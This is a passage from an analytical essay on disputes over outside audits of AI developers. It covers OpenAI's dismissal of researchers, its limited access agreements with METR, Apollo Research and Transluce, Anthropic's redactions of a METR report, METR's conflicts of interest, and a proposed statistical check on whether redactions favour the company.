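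A neutral reviewer could probably settle much of the dispute confidentially. The researchers' account is specific enough to check against OpenAI's policies at the time, Balesni's messages to his managers, and Wang's requests to the IT department. If those records support the researchers, OpenAI's case would depend on whatever else the company found.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could make audits worse, because auditors need staff who feel free to explain what they know. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would also help protect OpenAI's secrets, since staff can't reliably follow a rule they have to guess at. Bot Mutiny reports that an internal memo endorsed the letter's recommendations.

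Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a "pretext" for dropping METR or giving auditors much less access. Less than six weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR and three other organisations. Their access fell short of what Altman had promised, but no public evidence connects the shortfall to the dismissals.

Constantin says the House members' letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned OpenAI executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the letter, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered earlier questions from Congress on 31 August. The omission involved no claim about security or trade secrets,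 and whoever wrote the answer may not have known of the warnings. Still, it is a good reason for auditors to look for evidence themselves instead of relying on a company's answers.

### The distance between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November fall well short of the ongoing, employee-like access that Altman pledged on 12 September. The Transluce and Apollo Research projects last only weeks or months, and OpenAI decides whether to widen them.

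The gap is smaller in the kinds of material auditors can examine. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within the agreed scope. This access is much closer to what an audit of an alignment claim requires than a week of prompting a finished model.

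Limiting access to what a task requires is ordinary security practice, which developers also apply to their own employees. This could explain why Transluce and Apollo see different things, but not why all of Apollo's access should end after four months, when OpenAI will still be training new models. OpenAI called these agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the company is probably retreating from the pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

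Apollo's terms give some protection against pretexts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can report that too. Enforcement is the weak point, because the announced terms do not name anyone to decide the matter if OpenAI says a passage is confidential and Apollo thinks it is merely embarrassing.

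Apollo's complaint in December that OpenAI had narrowed its project is a first test of these terms. Readers know about the complaint because Apollo was free to make it. They can't yet judge whether OpenAI had a good reason, but Apollo's reports may help, since they are to list the questions Apollo could not assess.

### Anthropic's November redactions

Anthropic did better than OpenAI at naming a harm, saying that the evidence it removed could help other developers speed up. It also let METR read that evidence and tell readers how the redactions affected the report. Both are good signs that its objection to publication was sincere.

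The argument is a less convincing reason to refuse the House of Commons committee, which has since asked to read the full text in confidence. Anthropic could offer the committee a supervised reading, or a briefing from METR on the missing passages.

Anthropic had also published its own figure for how much AI was speeding up its research. Readers can reasonably be suspicious when a company publishes a reassuring figure and later withholds most of the evidence about it. But the underlying data would help a rival far more than the figure alone, so Anthropic could have an honest reason to withhold the data.

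The table applies the tests to all three disputes. "Unknown" means that the companies have not published enough to tell.

| Test | OpenAI's dismissals | OpenAI's terms for auditors | Anthropic's redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the objection name a route to harm? | In part: a suspected leak of model designs, with no details from OpenAI | In part: access follows need, which doesn't explain the time limits | Yes: rivals could develop AI faster |
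| Does the same rule apply to contractors and cloud hosts? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Is there a safer substitute? | OpenAI agreed in principle to support contact with outside experts | Yes: on-site projects with an agreed scope | Yes for METR; none for the committee |
| Can people disclose the refusal? | The researchers have spoken publicly | Yes, for Apollo and Transluce | Yes |
| Can someone neutral rule on it? | No neutral review reported | Nobody named | Nobody named |

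The row on contractors is effectively blank, although it may be the easiest for a developer to fill. Without naming the organisations, a company could publish which kinds of outside organisation can read its internal logs or use its unreleased models, and the security rules for each. Critics could then see whether auditors face stricter rules than other outsiders.

### Whether embedded auditors are too dependent to be a check

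Gyges argues that even generous access would not make METR a real check on Anthropic, first because of METR's social ties to AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at an audited company would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules.

METR's financial ties to AI companies are another concern. METR refuses cash from these companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI nonprofits. Coefficient Giving's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

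Coefficient Giving, under an earlier name, funded the research centre that METR split off from. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but points out that $10 million of its recent funding came through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

METR also has only about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges doubts that so few people could record what Anthropic does. This is a strong objection to relying on METR to supervise the company in general. It matters less for a specific question, because a small team can test a claim about 900,000 log entries by reading a well-chosen sample.

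The conflicts of interest are harder to dismiss. METR's published work offers some reassurance, since it publicly disputes Anthropic's position on whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But readers can't see which questions METR decided not to ask. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be cheap and expose none of Anthropic's secrets. Gyges also thinks Anthropic should have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond a right to publish.

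Mowshowitz gives the best reply, though he was writing about OpenAI. He notes that the company admitted these auditors voluntarily and that they are credible organisations doing valuable work. The agreed access is also much deeper than auditors had at the start of 2026. Depending on the project, it covers training checkpoints, monitoring records or internal performance data.

METR does useful work because it can discover and publish things that outsiders would otherwise never learn. But Gyges is correct that METR lacks the powers of a bank supervisor. Voluntary access is a poor reason to delay laws that would make access compulsory.

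Gyges goes further and says that choosing METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A friendly auditor could help a company avoid a stricter one. But the evidence for such a plan would be stronger if a developer cited its embedded auditors as a reason to oppose mandatory audits. OpenAI supports California's two auditing laws, which is evidence that it doesn't have this motive.

### The missing evidence of motive

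None of these disputes has produced public evidence that a company knowingly made a false secrecy claim. Such evidence might be an internal message asking someone to remove a passage because it was embarrassing, or a record of the company freely sharing the same information with a business partner. In the Theranos case, investigators could demand the company's records and question its staff under oath. Auditors can't do that, and the fired OpenAI researchers can describe only what managers told them.

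Auditors could gather some evidence themselves by noting whether each passage a company removes would have helped or hurt its reputation. Suppose a company removes 20 passages purely because they would be useful to rivals, and each is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to the company. The chance that 16 or more of them are unfavourable is then

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.6%.

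A count that lopsided would need an explanation, and the auditor could ask the company for one before publication. The explanation might be innocent, since evidence that AI is automating a company's research could be both the most alarming material in a report and the most useful to rivals. The auditor would need the company's advance agreement to publish the count, but a company that removes passages only to protect its secrets would have little reason to refuse.
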